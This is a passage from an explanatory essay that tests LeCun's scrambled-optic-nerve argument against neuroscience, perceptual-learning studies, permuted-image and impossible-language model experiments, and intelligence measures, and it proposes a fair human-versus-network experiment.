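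Connections within V1 are much shorter than that. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found that in ferrets, the neurons connected to a given spot in V1 lay within an area of about 4.8 by 1.7 millimetres. Even if the connections to a spot in human V1 filled a circle 4.8 millimetres across, that circle would contain on average fewer than one of the hundred fibres that were closest to a given fibre before the operation.

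LeCun's premise that cortical neurons connect only locally is a simplification. V1 exchanges signals with other visual areas, whose neurons respond to larger parts of the scene. Wandell describes patients with damage to the centre of the retina, in whom the matching part of V1 was silent when they only looked at pictures but became active when they did a memory task, even one that used sounds or touch. V1 therefore receives signals from distant parts of the brain. But the later visual areas also contain maps of the visual field, more than twenty in all, so scrambling signals at the optic nerve would disrupt their inputs too.

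### How far the map can change

Wandell concludes that activity can adjust connections over about 1 to 3 millimetres and that the large-scale map is fixed early in development. If so, a brain could not reconnect former neighbours that scrambling had put 21 millimetres apart.

Evidence from adult animals once favoured large-scale reorganisation of the cortex but now points against it. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups reported that when part of an adult animal's cortex lost its input, neighbouring inputs took it over across several millimetres or more. Wandell and colleagues expected to confirm this in macaques. They damaged matching spots in both retinas, which left part of V1 without input, and scanned the animals for seven and a half months. The unresponsive region hardly shrank, and electrode recordings showed the same result. Several researchers who had reported the earlier results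 objected that brain scans measure neural activity poorly, but this objection does not apply to the electrode recordings.

People born without working cones are more relevant to LeCun's claim about infancy. Cones are the receptors for colour and fine detail, and the only receptors at the very centre of the retina, so part of these people's V1 has never had its usual input. Wandell and other researchers reported in 2002 that other inputs had taken over this region. However, only one of the three people they studied had a genetically confirmed total lack of cone function, and he did not show the effect. A larger study with better screening found in 2023 that the region stays unresponsive, which suggests that even a lifetime without the normal input had not caused a major rearrangement.

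The brain can use a map that formed abnormally. In a few people the optic nerves never cross, so all the fibres from each eye go to the side of the brain that eye is on. Each small part of V1 then responds to two widely separated places in the visual field. These people lack stereoscopic vision and usually have involuntary eye movements, but they can read, find their way around and play sports. But their V1 contains two orderly maps laid over each other, so it still has the local structure that LeCun's device would remove.

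### Optic nerves that grow back in disorder

The nearest natural counterpart to LeCun's operation occurs in a lizard, *Ctenophorus ornatus*. If its optic nerve is cut, the fibres grow back to the brain, but they form only a crude map, which later breaks down. *Failure to form a stable topographic map during optic nerve regeneration* (2003) reports that the lizards end up blind in the affected eye. In goldfish, by contrast, the regrown map becomes more precise.

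In *Training on a Visual Task Improves the Outcome of Optic Nerve Regeneration* (2003), Beazley, Rodger and colleagues tested whether practice could help the lizards. They taught the animals to catch prey shown to either eye, then cut one optic nerve. While it regrew, they showed prey only to the affected eye of one group and only to the healthy eye of the other. A year later, when using the affected eye, the first group turned towards prey and caught it, while the second group hardly turned and caught nothing. The map was orderly in the first group and disordered in the second.

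The lizards with a disordered map had no useful vision, as LeCun would expect, but visual practice during regrowth prevented the disorder from lasting. The practice apparently worked by restoring the map, and no lizard learned to see through a disordered one.

The lizards also had advantages that LeCun's patient would lack. Their fibres could still move, and Rodger, King and colleagues (2006), in *Changing Pax6 Expression Correlates with Axon Outgrowth and Restoration of Topography*, found that in untrained animals they remain in a state of regrowth. A crude map had also formed before it decayed, so practice had some order to build on. The disorder also differed from a permutation, which keeps every fibre's signal separate. In the lizards, many parts of the retina came to project to each place in the midbrain, which mixes their signals together.

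Chemical guidance can still work after an injury in other animals. In *Optic nerve regeneration in larval zebrafish*, regrowing fibres reached their proper places on the map even when they had entered the wrong side of the brain. The National Eye Institute's *Use it or lose it* describes treated adult mice whose regrown fibres reached correct targets and partly restored their vision. This kind of repair would not work against LeCun's device, because each fibre beyond the cut would still end at its own chemically marked target but would carry signals from somewhere else.

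### Goggles, rotated eyes and rerouted senses

Nearly all of the changes made in the better-known experiments on altered vision leave neighbouring points as neighbours. The experiments are therefore limited evidence that a brain can adapt to almost any input, although they are sometimes taken to show this.

| Change | Do neighbouring points stay neighbours? |
|---|---|
| Inverting goggles | Yes |
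| Surgically rotated eyes | Yes |
| Vision routed to the auditory cortex | Mostly |
| Pictures turned into touch | Yes, on the skin |
| Pictures turned into sound | Largely, in pitch and time |
| Amblyopia | Roughly, if the misplaced connections end close to their targets |
| LeCun's device | Almost never |

The psychologist George Stratton wore reversing spectacles for 87 hours in the 1890s and concluded that upright vision does not require an upside-down image on the retina. *The world is upside down* notes that his spectacles covered only one eye and showed a small part of the scene. In later Innsbruck experiments associated with Ivo Kohler, participants also reported upright vision after about a week.

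A more recent experiment did not reproduce those reports. Four men wore inverting prisms or mirrors for a week or more. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they rode bicycles. None regained upright vision, and copying a model with building blocks still took them twice as long as normal on the last day. Brain scans of three of the men showed that their visual maps had not flipped. The men had learned new links between what they saw and how they moved. Learning such links does not require the cortex to learn which points are neighbours.

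Some animals fail to adapt even to a rotation. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry turned the eyes of fish and amphibians upside down, and *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* reports that training never corrected their inverted vision. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, however, reports that frogs can eventually correct their wiring. Kittens and adult cats with rotated eyes did not adjust, and within days they almost stopped using their vision.

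These failures suggest a kind of specialisation that LeCun's argument omits. A convolutional network trained from scratch on upside-down pictures has no trouble with them, because it can learn upside-down filters. An animal's brain also links places on the retina to body movements, and rotating the image disrupts those links even though neighbouring points stay together. If a patient with LeCun's device saw badly, the brain's local wiring might be only part of the reason.

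Experiments on newborn ferrets provide the best evidence that cortex can organise an unfamiliar kind of input. Researchers removed the normal inputs to the auditory part of the thalamus, and fibres from the retina grew into it, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. The auditory cortex normally has a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, from low to high, but *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (1990) reports that in these ferrets it developed a two-dimensional map of visual space. The map arose partly from connections typical of the auditory pathway and partly from the pattern of activity in the retina. Retinal activity thus helped to arrange neighbouring points of the visual field in cortex that had not evolved for images.

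Sharma and colleagues found that individual neurons in the rerouted cortex were as selective for the orientation of an edge as neurons in normal V1. Their arrangement was less orderly, with about a quarter as many pinwheels, the points around which preferred orientations rotate. The ferrets treated lights seen through this pathway as lights and not as sounds, though they saw less fine detail than through the normal one. This gives some support to Hassabis's side, because the same cortex learned to handle two very different senses, but the retinal fibres arrived with much of their order intact.

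Sensory substitution devices, which turn camera images into touch or sound for blind people, also keep the layout of the image. Some press a coarse version of the picture onto the skin. Others scan the picture from left to right and turn height into pitch and brightness into loudness, so neighbouring pixels produce sounds that are close in pitch or time. Users can learn to recognise objects with these devices, which shows that pictures need not arrive through the eyes, but the brain still receives them with their layout intact.

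Amblyopia might involve a small, natural scramble. *Human visual performance for identifying letters affected by physiologically-inspired scrambling* notes that researchers have developed several ways of measuring scrambling in amblyopic and healthy vision. If misplaced connections persist in people with amblyopia, years of looking have not corrected even modest displacements. That would support LeCun, but only weakly, because the brain tends to ignore signals from an amblyopic eye and so gets little practice with them.

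### Learning to recognise visual noise

People can learn to recognise images that look like meaningless noise. In *Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) had people practise telling apart faces and artificial textures over several days, and performance improved by up to 400%. People became better at extracting the useful information from each image, but the random variation in their responses, measured by showing identical images twice, did not change.

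Hussain's *Perceptual learning of complex patterns* (2009) used a similar task, in which people saw a texture for a fifth of a second, partly hidden by random noise, and then picked it out from a set of ten. People improved whether they started out good or bad at the task, and they still identified the familiar patterns better a year later. Memory Key's *The durability and specificity of perceptual learning* (2011) describes an experiment in which six people learned textures in only two one-hour sessions of 840 trials.

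This kind of learning is narrow. In Hussain's experiments, the improvement disappeared when light and dark were reversed in the textures, and the learning was specific to their orientation. A person could learn to recognise ten textures by memorising a distinctive blob in each, which would not help with an eleventh.

The textures also differ from scrambled photographs. Hussain and Bennett (2020), in *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, describe theirs as band-limited, meaning they contain only details within a certain range of sizes. Nearby pixels in such a texture are related, unlike those in a fully scrambled photograph, so the local detectors in a normal visual system can pick up some of its structure.

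Experiments with pigeons show how much a result can depend on whether the learner gets to practise. *Pigeons Are Sensitive to the Spatial Organization of Complex Visual Stimuli* describes birds that learned to tell apart line drawings of four objects, such as a watering can and a desk lamp. When the researchers rearranged the parts of each object and tested the birds without letting them practise on the new versions, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. In a second experiment, pigeons practised with rearranged objects and learned to distinguish four arrangements of the same parts.

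*Avian Visual Cognition* gives the final accuracy as 75.9% for the rearranged objects and 80.5% for pigeons that had learned intact ones. Chance was 25%, so the birds' above-chance accuracy on the rearranged objects was 92% of that for intact ones. The small difference is impressive because the rearranged drawings should have been harder: they shared all their parts, while the intact drawings showed four different objects. But each bird had only four pictures to learn, and the parts themselves remained whole.

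### Memorising and generalising

Neither the texture experiments nor the pigeon experiment required the learner to apply a rule to new images under the same permutation. A learner can label a hundred scrambled photographs of cats and dogs by memorising them, but to label a new one it needs to know something about how cats and dogs look in the scrambled layout.

Memory can be enough to recognise new scrambled images if the learner compares images pixel by pixel. A nearest-neighbour classifier only memorises its training images, yet it generalises equally well on natural and scrambled ones. To do the same, a person would have to judge how similar two noise patterns are at every pixel across the whole picture. People whose learning disappears when light and dark are swapped probably don't compare images this way, though nobody seems to have tested this with scrambled photographs.

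Turning a picture upside down is also a fixed permutation, and two hours of practice at recognising upside-down faces improved people's recognition of upside-down faces they had not practised. But this permutation keeps every pair of neighbouring pixels adjacent, and the learners already knew a great deal about faces.

### The missing human experiment

No known published study has trained people on many whole images under one fixed random permutation and then tested them on new ones. The closest lead is *Discriminating Scrambled Images with Covarying Domains and Seeds* (2022), in which Searston, Tangen and colleagues set out to test whether people can tell large sets of natural images apart. The title suggests that each set had its own random scramble. If so, people could have told the sets apart by features of the scrambles, without learning what the images in a set had in common.

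A better experiment would use small pictures, perhaps 16×16 pixels, enlarged so that people can see every pixel. At 840 trials an hour, 20 hours of practice would provide 16,800 labelled images. With two equally common categories, the labels could carry up to 16,800 bits, ten times the 1,684 bits needed to specify a permutation of 256 pixels. The pictures should be greyscale, and each should contain the same set of brightness values, so that nobody can succeed by learning that one category is darker. They should also show unfamiliar shapes, to reduce the advantage that a lifetime of ordinary vision gives to the unscrambled version.

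Separate groups of people would practise with different versions of the same pictures:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layout | How hard the categories are to learn |
| Rotated or smoothly warped | The effect of an unfamiliar layout that keeps neighbours together |
| One fixed permutation | The additional effect of separating neighbours |
| A new scramble for each picture | Whether any clues remain that do not depend on layout |

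After training, everyone in the fixed-permutation group would classify new pictures, half scrambled with the permutation they had practised and half with a different one. Comparing the two would separate knowledge of the practised layout from general practice with scrambled pictures. No picture should appear twice during training. *Position-Specific Learning* took a similar precaution, changing its textures at random on every trial so that people could not memorise them. The researchers should also train convolutional and fully connected networks on the same pictures in the same order, to show whether people lose more or less accuracy from scrambling than a network with local wiring.

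People who looked at scrambled pictures on a screen would still be using an intact optic nerve, and each eye movement would shift the scrambled picture across the retina. LeCun's device scrambles the signals after they leave the eye, so the permutation would stay fixed relative to the retina as the eye moved. Goggles with a camera and an eye tracker could imitate this by selecting the part of the scene the wearer was looking at, scrambling it, and keeping the scrambled picture fixed relative to the eye. The wearer could then learn from the effects of movement, as people with inverting goggles do. A touch-based sensory substitution device would be simpler, because its software could permute the pixels before converting them to touch.

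Adults who failed at all of this might have succeeded as infants. Michael May, one of Wandell's cases, lost his sight at the age of three and had an operation 43 years later that gave one eye a clear image. His vision remained poor, even though the image was not scrambled and the basic map in his visual cortex had survived. An experiment on early learning would therefore have to raise young animals with scrambled input and compare them with animals that had worn the same equipment with the pixels in their ordinary order.

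## Comparing learners across natural and altered objectives

An experimenter who tests several learners on natural and scrambled images must choose a score and decide how much weight to give each set of images. These choices can change which learner ranks highest.

### Three ways to score the loss

The simplest score is the absolute drop, which is accuracy on the natural objective minus accuracy on the permuted one. The retained share also corrects for guessing:

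retained share = (*A*_scrambled − *c*) / (*A*_natural − *c*)

where *A* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. Subtracting *c* matters most when there are few classes. A learner that falls from 90% to 70% on a two-class task keeps 78% of its raw accuracy but only half of its advantage over guessing.

A third score, the data ratio, is how many times as much training data a learner needs to reach the same accuracy on scrambled images as on natural ones. A learner that reaches 60% with 5,000 natural images but needs 40,000 scrambled ones has a data ratio of 8. This score distinguishes learners that need more data for scrambled images from learners that never reach the target accuracy on them. However, it requires training on many dataset sizes, varies with the target accuracy, and is undefined if the learner never reaches the target. A permutation-indifferent learner has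 a ratio of 1 at every target.

The number of bits needed to specify a permutation gives a rough idea of how much extra data to expect. At 3.3 bits per label, a learner that worked out the exact pixel permutation of handwritten digits from labels alone would need at least 1,900 labelled digits just for that, though correlations between pixels could reduce the number.

Jaegle and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies are enough to calculate the drop and the retained share. With 1,000 classes, *c* is 0.1%, so ResNet-50's retained share is (39.4 − 0.1) / (73.5 − 0.1) = 0.54.

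| Network | Natural | Scrambled | Drop in points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 39.4% | 34.1 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, 16×16 patches (ViT-B/16) | 76.7% | 61.7% | 15.0 | 0.80 |
| Transformer, single pixels | 57.0% | 57.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Perceiver, original coordinates | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0 | 1.00 |

The shares for ResNet-50 and the patch-based transformer are probably too high because the original coordinates and the crops revealed some of the layout.

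### Why a small drop is not a merit in itself

A program that guesses at random has a drop of zero. Its retained share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, but a program that beats guessing by the same small margin on both versions has a perfect share of 1. The single-pixel transformer and the better Perceiver also have shares of 1, although their accuracies differ by 21 points.

The retained share measures how far a skill depends on the pixel layout, but it is a poor measure of how good the learner is. An engineer could even raise a network's share by making the network worse. For example, if a change cut the accuracy of Ivan's convolutional network on natural photographs from 88.9% to 57.3%, its accuracy on scrambled ones, its share would rise from 0.60 to 1 without the network improving at anything. Ivan's fully connected network comes close to this case, with 59.3% on both.

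### How much each objective counts

ResNet-50 beats the single-pixel transformer by 16.5 points on natural photographs and loses to it by 17.6 points on scrambled ones. Naming an overall winner requires a weight *w* for the natural objective, with 1 − *w* left for the permuted one. ResNet-50 wins if

73.5*w* + 39.4(1 − *w*) > 57.0

which is true when *w* is above 0.52. With equal weights, the transformer wins by about half a point.

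The transformer was at a disadvantage because it was given images of only 64×64 pixels, about a twelfth as many pixels as in the full-size images. Jaegle and colleagues got similar results with 96×96 pixels but had to use fewer layers. A transformer that could process every pixel of the full-size images might perform best across a wider range of weights.

Other pairs of learners have very different thresholds. On CIFAR-10, Ivan's convolutional network beats the fully connected one whenever the natural objective has more than 6% of the weight. On ImageNet, the patch-based transformer beats the Perceiver with learned positions only when that weight is above 61%. The transformer beats ResNet-50 at any weight because it is more accurate on both the natural and scrambled images.

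Even that ranking can change with a third objective. Jaegle and colleagues also trained networks to recognise objects in 40 categories from about 2,000 points on their surfaces. They arranged the points randomly on a two-dimensional grid and attached each point's spatial coordinates. ResNet-50 scored 66.3% and the transformer with 16×16 patches only 59.6%, perhaps because each patch combined up to 256 unrelated points. A transformer reached 78.9% with 2×2 patches and 82.1% with single points. The Perceiver scored 85.7%. PointNet++, a network designed for such data and given extra geometric information, scored highest at 91.9%.

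### Counting every labelling equally

Comparing learners with equal weight on every possible objective cannot show that one is better than another. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, developed in the 1990s, show that any two learners have the same expected accuracy on unseen inputs when averaged over every way of labelling the inputs.

The sixteen black-and-white images of four pixels show why. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to label them "yes" or "no". If a learner has seen the labels of ten images, 64 of these labellings fit what it has seen, one for each way to label the other six. Each unseen image is labelled "yes" in half of the 64 and "no" in the other half. The learner therefore gets 50% on average on the unseen images whatever it answers, even if it always chooses the opposite of what the examples suggest.

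Giving every permutation the same weight is very different, because moving the pixels in the task of comparing the top and bottom rows produces only six rules, one for each pair of positions the top row can move to. A learner that knows this needs just three examples, the images with a single white pixel at position 1, 2 or 3. Each label shows whether that position belongs to the pair, and position 4 belongs if only one of the others does. The learner can then label the other thirteen images without error.

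Permuted versions of a real dataset have much in common, including the distances between images, so some learners can do better than others across all of them. If every permutation of ImageNet counted equally, the natural layout would have almost no weight, and the single-pixel transformer would beat ResNet-50 by nearly 18 points. Learners tie in the no-free-lunch theorems because the average includes every labelling, and the vast majority of labellings have no pattern to learn.

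### Counting simpler objectives more

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed giving simple objectives more weight. Their measure scores an agent *a* by

Υ(*a*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(*a*, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ that give bounded rewards. *V*(*a*, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Image recognition can be treated as one such environment, which shows pictures and rewards correct answers.

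A scrambled objective usually needs a longer program than the natural one because the program must specify the permutation as well as the photographs. This assumes that the shortest program for photographs uses the ordinary layout, which seems likely because such a program can describe objects and lighting. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image takes about 8,800 bits, so the scrambled objective has about 2⁻⁸⁸⁰⁰ times the weight of the natural one.

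But there are also about 2⁸⁸⁰⁰ permutations. Suppose a program needs *b* further bits to say that a permutation follows. All the scrambled objectives together then have

2⁸⁸⁰⁰ × 2^(−(8800 + *b*)) = 2^(−*b*)

times the weight of the natural one. If *b* is 10, this is about a thousandth, and ResNet-50 beats the single-pixel transformer easily. A smaller *b* would help the transformer, and *b* depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter's definition does not fix. Permutations with short descriptions, such as the one that reverses the binary digits of row and column numbers, also count for far more than this calculation allows. The measure therefore favours the natural layout over any particular scramble, but does not by itself settle how much scrambling should count overall. Nobody can compute it exactly either, because no general method finds the shortest program.

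### Controlling for priors and experience

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent's skill regardless of where it came from, so building the right answers into an agent raises its score just as much as making it better at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill alone because an engineer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. He recommends that test designers state what knowledge a test assumes. For comparisons with people, he recommends tasks that need only knowledge humans acquire very early, such as basic ideas about objects, number and geometry.

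The ImageNet comparison partly meets this standard. All the networks trained on the same labelled photographs, and scrambling shows how much some of them gained from built-in assumptions about image layout. Under Chollet's definition, the data ratio would be a better measure than final accuracy, because the definition takes into account how much experience a learner needs.

### A video game that defeats expectations

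Scrambling pixels is one way to separate a learner from the structure it expects. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this by changing the appearance of a game but not its rules. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. Dubey and colleagues told people to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. For each version, 120 people recruited online played the game once. These are the average results for eight of the versions:

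| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures resembling platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures as above, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
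| Plain blocks, with many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

People clearly used their expectations about keys and doors. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original version, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty of the last version, because many people gave up before finishing, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

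The visual changes left the layout, the rewards and the shortest route intact, so someone who had memorised the route could finish any of these versions equally fast. They removed or reversed links between how things look and what they do. If all ladders share a new texture, a player can work out what it means at the first ladder and apply that to the rest, but if every ladder looks different, the player has to learn what each one does separately.

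Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Plain blocks, decoys and confusing textures made no significant difference. The program needed nearly twice as many actions when every platform looked different, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network. They averaged only successful runs, so a version that caused more failures could look easier than it was.

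In a simpler comparison, with 40 people per version, new textures raised the number of key presses people needed to finish a game from about 3,000 to 6,500. The program needed about 4 million for both versions. The change therefore hurt the program less in relative terms, but people still finished the altered game with about 600 times fewer actions. Unlike the program, they also had a lifetime of experience with objects.

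Expectations can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a visible princess and invisible rewards elsewhere. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Languages with shuffled words

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to language. Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as they learn real ones. To test this, Kallini and colleagues altered about 100 million words of English in several ways and trained GPT-2 small, a transformer that predicts text from left to right, from scratch on each version. They scored each model by its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the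 next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

One version shuffled each sentence at random, like a per-image scramble. Another applied the same permutation to all sentences with the same number of tokens, which is the closest equivalent to a fixed pixel permutation. The random shuffle gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles. Shuffling within small windows raised perplexity less, and reversing sentences made little difference. Ordinary English was always easiest.

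Only the random shuffle loses information. A sentence of ten different words has 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling it at random can add up to 22 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. A fixed shuffle is reversible and keeps each sentence the same length. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a change leaves the average uncertainty per token the same for a perfect predictor, so any increase in perplexity is due to the model.

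The fixed shuffle is still harder to deal with than its counterpart for images. A model that reads from left to right does not have a sentence's length in advance, as Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anything Goes?*, so it cannot determine at the start which permutation applies.

Someya and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to a loss of locality. They made 124 versions of a corpus of news text and measured how unpredictable each token was given the three before it. This measure was 2.92 for ordinary English, 2.98 for reversed sentences and 4.60 for fixed shuffles. It explained about 92% of the variation in prediction error between versions, for both a transformer and a recurrent network. The evidence is correlational, but it resembles the results for images, where networks also perform worse when related items are far apart.

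### Conflicting replications

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 languages, and their results mostly agreed with those of Kallini and colleagues. The natural version was easier than any of its altered versions in every language except Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But some natural languages were harder than altered versions of others. For example, Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English shuffled in windows of three tokens.

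Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found almost no preference for natural language. Across nine languages and six alterations, the natural version was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. This count gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, and it includes mild changes such as swapping the first and third tokens. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, and they acknowledge that these differences might explain the conflict.

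Their use of whole words as tokens probably doesn't explain this by itself. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues also kept words whole when they shuffled ten European languages in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (2026), and irregular word order raised prediction error in all ten. Reversing the word order again had little effect.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models learn many impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the others are hard because they are more complex or random. They are right about the random shuffle, but fixed shuffles add very little complexity, measured by description length. Mayer Martins and colleagues used one permutation for each sentence length up to 80 words. Specifying all 80 takes about 13,800 bits, or 0.02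 bits for each of their 650,000 training sentences.

A learner can also be slower on an altered objective without doing worse in the end. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, generated several independent streams of symbols and wrote them either one after another or interleaved:

```
one after another    a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3 c1 c2 c3
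interleaved          a1 b1 c1 a2 b2 c2 a3 b3 c3
```

In the interleaved version, the nearest symbol that helps to predict the next one is three places back. McInnerney and colleagues used distances from two to nine. GPT-2's final error was within 1% of the best possible in every case, but it needed more training to reach this level with interleaved streams, and generally more as the distance grew. A score based on the training needed would show this difference, but one based on final accuracy would miss it. A model that fills in gaps using the text on both sides learned the two versions equally fast, so the delay may come from predicting left to right.

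Larger models seem to lose less. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of several sizes on altered English and measured how much higher perplexity was than on the ordinary version:

| Alteration | Reversible? | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second token moved to the front | Yes | 30% | 15% | 10% |
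| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | Yes | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | No | 84% | 92% | 39% |

Size may not be the main reason. Among the Qwen models, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell only at 14 billion. The Llama and Qwen models had also trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Their results show what a learner with extensive natural experience can do after further practice, whereas Kallini and colleagues tested what a model learns from scratch.

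### What a fair comparison of people and machines needs

None of the language experiments included people. Raising children on a shuffled language would be unethical, and adults already know at least one ordinary language. Scrambled images are easier to study in people, although nobody seems to have published the matching experiment.

The alteration should be reversible, so that a perfect learner would do equally well on both versions. The researchers should also train a permutation-indifferent network as a check. If its average accuracy differs between the versions by more than chance would explain, the set-up has a fault, such as cropping images after scrambling them. Dubey and colleagues similarly used their reinforcement learner to check that the altered games were not harder just because they looked more complicated.

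Unlike in Malik and colleagues' experiment, people and networks should see the same labelled images, the same number of times, with the same feedback. The test images and possible answers should also be the same. Testing both groups at several points during training would let researchers compare learning speed as well as final accuracy.

Adults have years of experience with ordinary vision, so giving them and the networks equal practice with scrambled images does not make their prior experience equal. The experiment therefore needs two copies of each network, one trained from scratch and one first trained on natural photographs. Comparing the copies would show whether earlier experience helps or hinders learning.

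The results should include people who give up and training runs that fail, because leaving them out makes a hard version look easier. Payment should depend on accuracy, so people have a reason to persist when the pictures look like noise. The researchers should choose the score and the weight of each objective before they see any results. With ResNet-50 and the single-pixel transformer, raising the natural objective's weight from 50% to 55% would change the winner.

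## What the test says about general intelligence

LeCun uses the optic-nerve case to argue that human intelligence as a whole is specialised. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A general learner would do as well on a permuted objective as on the natural one.
- Human vision would not, even with practice from infancy.
- Human intelligence is therefore specialised.

The argument supports a conclusion only about vision. Extending it to general intelligence requires another premise, that people's other abilities depend on the form of their inputs as vision does. The claim about vision is also untested, although anatomical evidence about the brain's wiring gives it some support.

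Requiring a learner to do as well on scrambled images as on ordinary ones is an odd standard for generality. A nearest-neighbour classifier meets it perfectly, since scrambling never changes its answers. A learner that scored 90% on ordinary photographs and 80% on scrambled ones would fail, although it would easily beat Ivan's fully connected network, which scored 59% on both. It would be more reasonable to expect a general learner to do well on scrambled images after enough practice. By that standard, LeCun would need to claim more than that the patient would never see as well as normal.

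### From the optic nerve to chess

LeCun described the operation in 2019, in episode 36 of Lex Fridman's AI Podcast, to explain why he dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Fridman objected that people can learn in many domains. LeCun answered that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He gave the example of a gas, which people describe with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, while treating everything they don't know about its molecules as entropy. He suggested that the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people are not wired to perceive.

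He returned to the subject in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode published on 15 December. His main example this time was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people play it badly compared with computers because they explore possible moves slowly and have too little memory. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

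Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues answered them in February 2026, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They add that some animals have abilities people lack, such as echolocation, but they do not use the optic-nerve case.

Playing chess badly is weaker evidence of specialisation than losing accuracy on scrambled images, because slow search and a small memory would handicap any player, however general. A chess program would also play worse if it could examine only one position a second. Scrambling the pixels changes only the layout of the input, not the learner's speed or memory, so a loss of accuracy is much better evidence that the learner was fitted to the original layout.

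Scrambling the pixels also makes the claim about human adaptability easier to test. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Yet people do calculus and fly aircraft, though neither skill helped anyone survive in prehistory. If the evolved range includes every task people master, no human success can be evidence against the claim. With scrambled pixels, an experimenter can choose the permutation in advance and compare the results with those for the ordinary layout, so LeCun's prediction could turn out to be wrong.

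### Counting Boolean functions

LeCun's other argument counts the tasks that a visual system might face. He treats each of the million fibres in an optic nerve as a bit, and a task as a rule that answers yes or no to every pattern of bits. Such a rule is a Boolean function. A million bits can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, and each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (In the 2019 interview, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.)

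A fuller version of the count compares this number with the capacity of a brain. It assumes 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) synapses, the connections between neurons, which matches the figure from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. At 32 bits per synapse, a brain holds 3.2×10¹⁵ bits and can represent at most 2^(3.2×10¹⁵) functions.

This estimate leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. With 10¹¹ neurons, identifying the two at either end takes about 73 bits, which raises the total to about 10¹⁶ bits. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because a machine that could represent every function would need 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with 301,030 digits.

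LeCun is right that a brain can compute only a minute fraction of these functions, but the same is true of everything else, including a computer that stored one bit in each of the observable universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The number of functions therefore can't be used to distinguish specialised learners from general ones.

Counting the functions that learners can represent can even rank their generality in the wrong order. A fully connected network with a million inputs and a thousand hidden units has about a billion weights. At 32 bits each, it can represent at most 2^(3.2×10¹⁰) functions, far below the limit for a brain, so by this count the network is more specialised. Yet the network's expected accuracy is the same for every pixel layout, while a brain's depends on the layout if LeCun is right about the visual cortex.

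A machine that could represent every function would not necessarily learn well. Like any learner, it would still need an inductive bias to choose among the functions that fit its examples.

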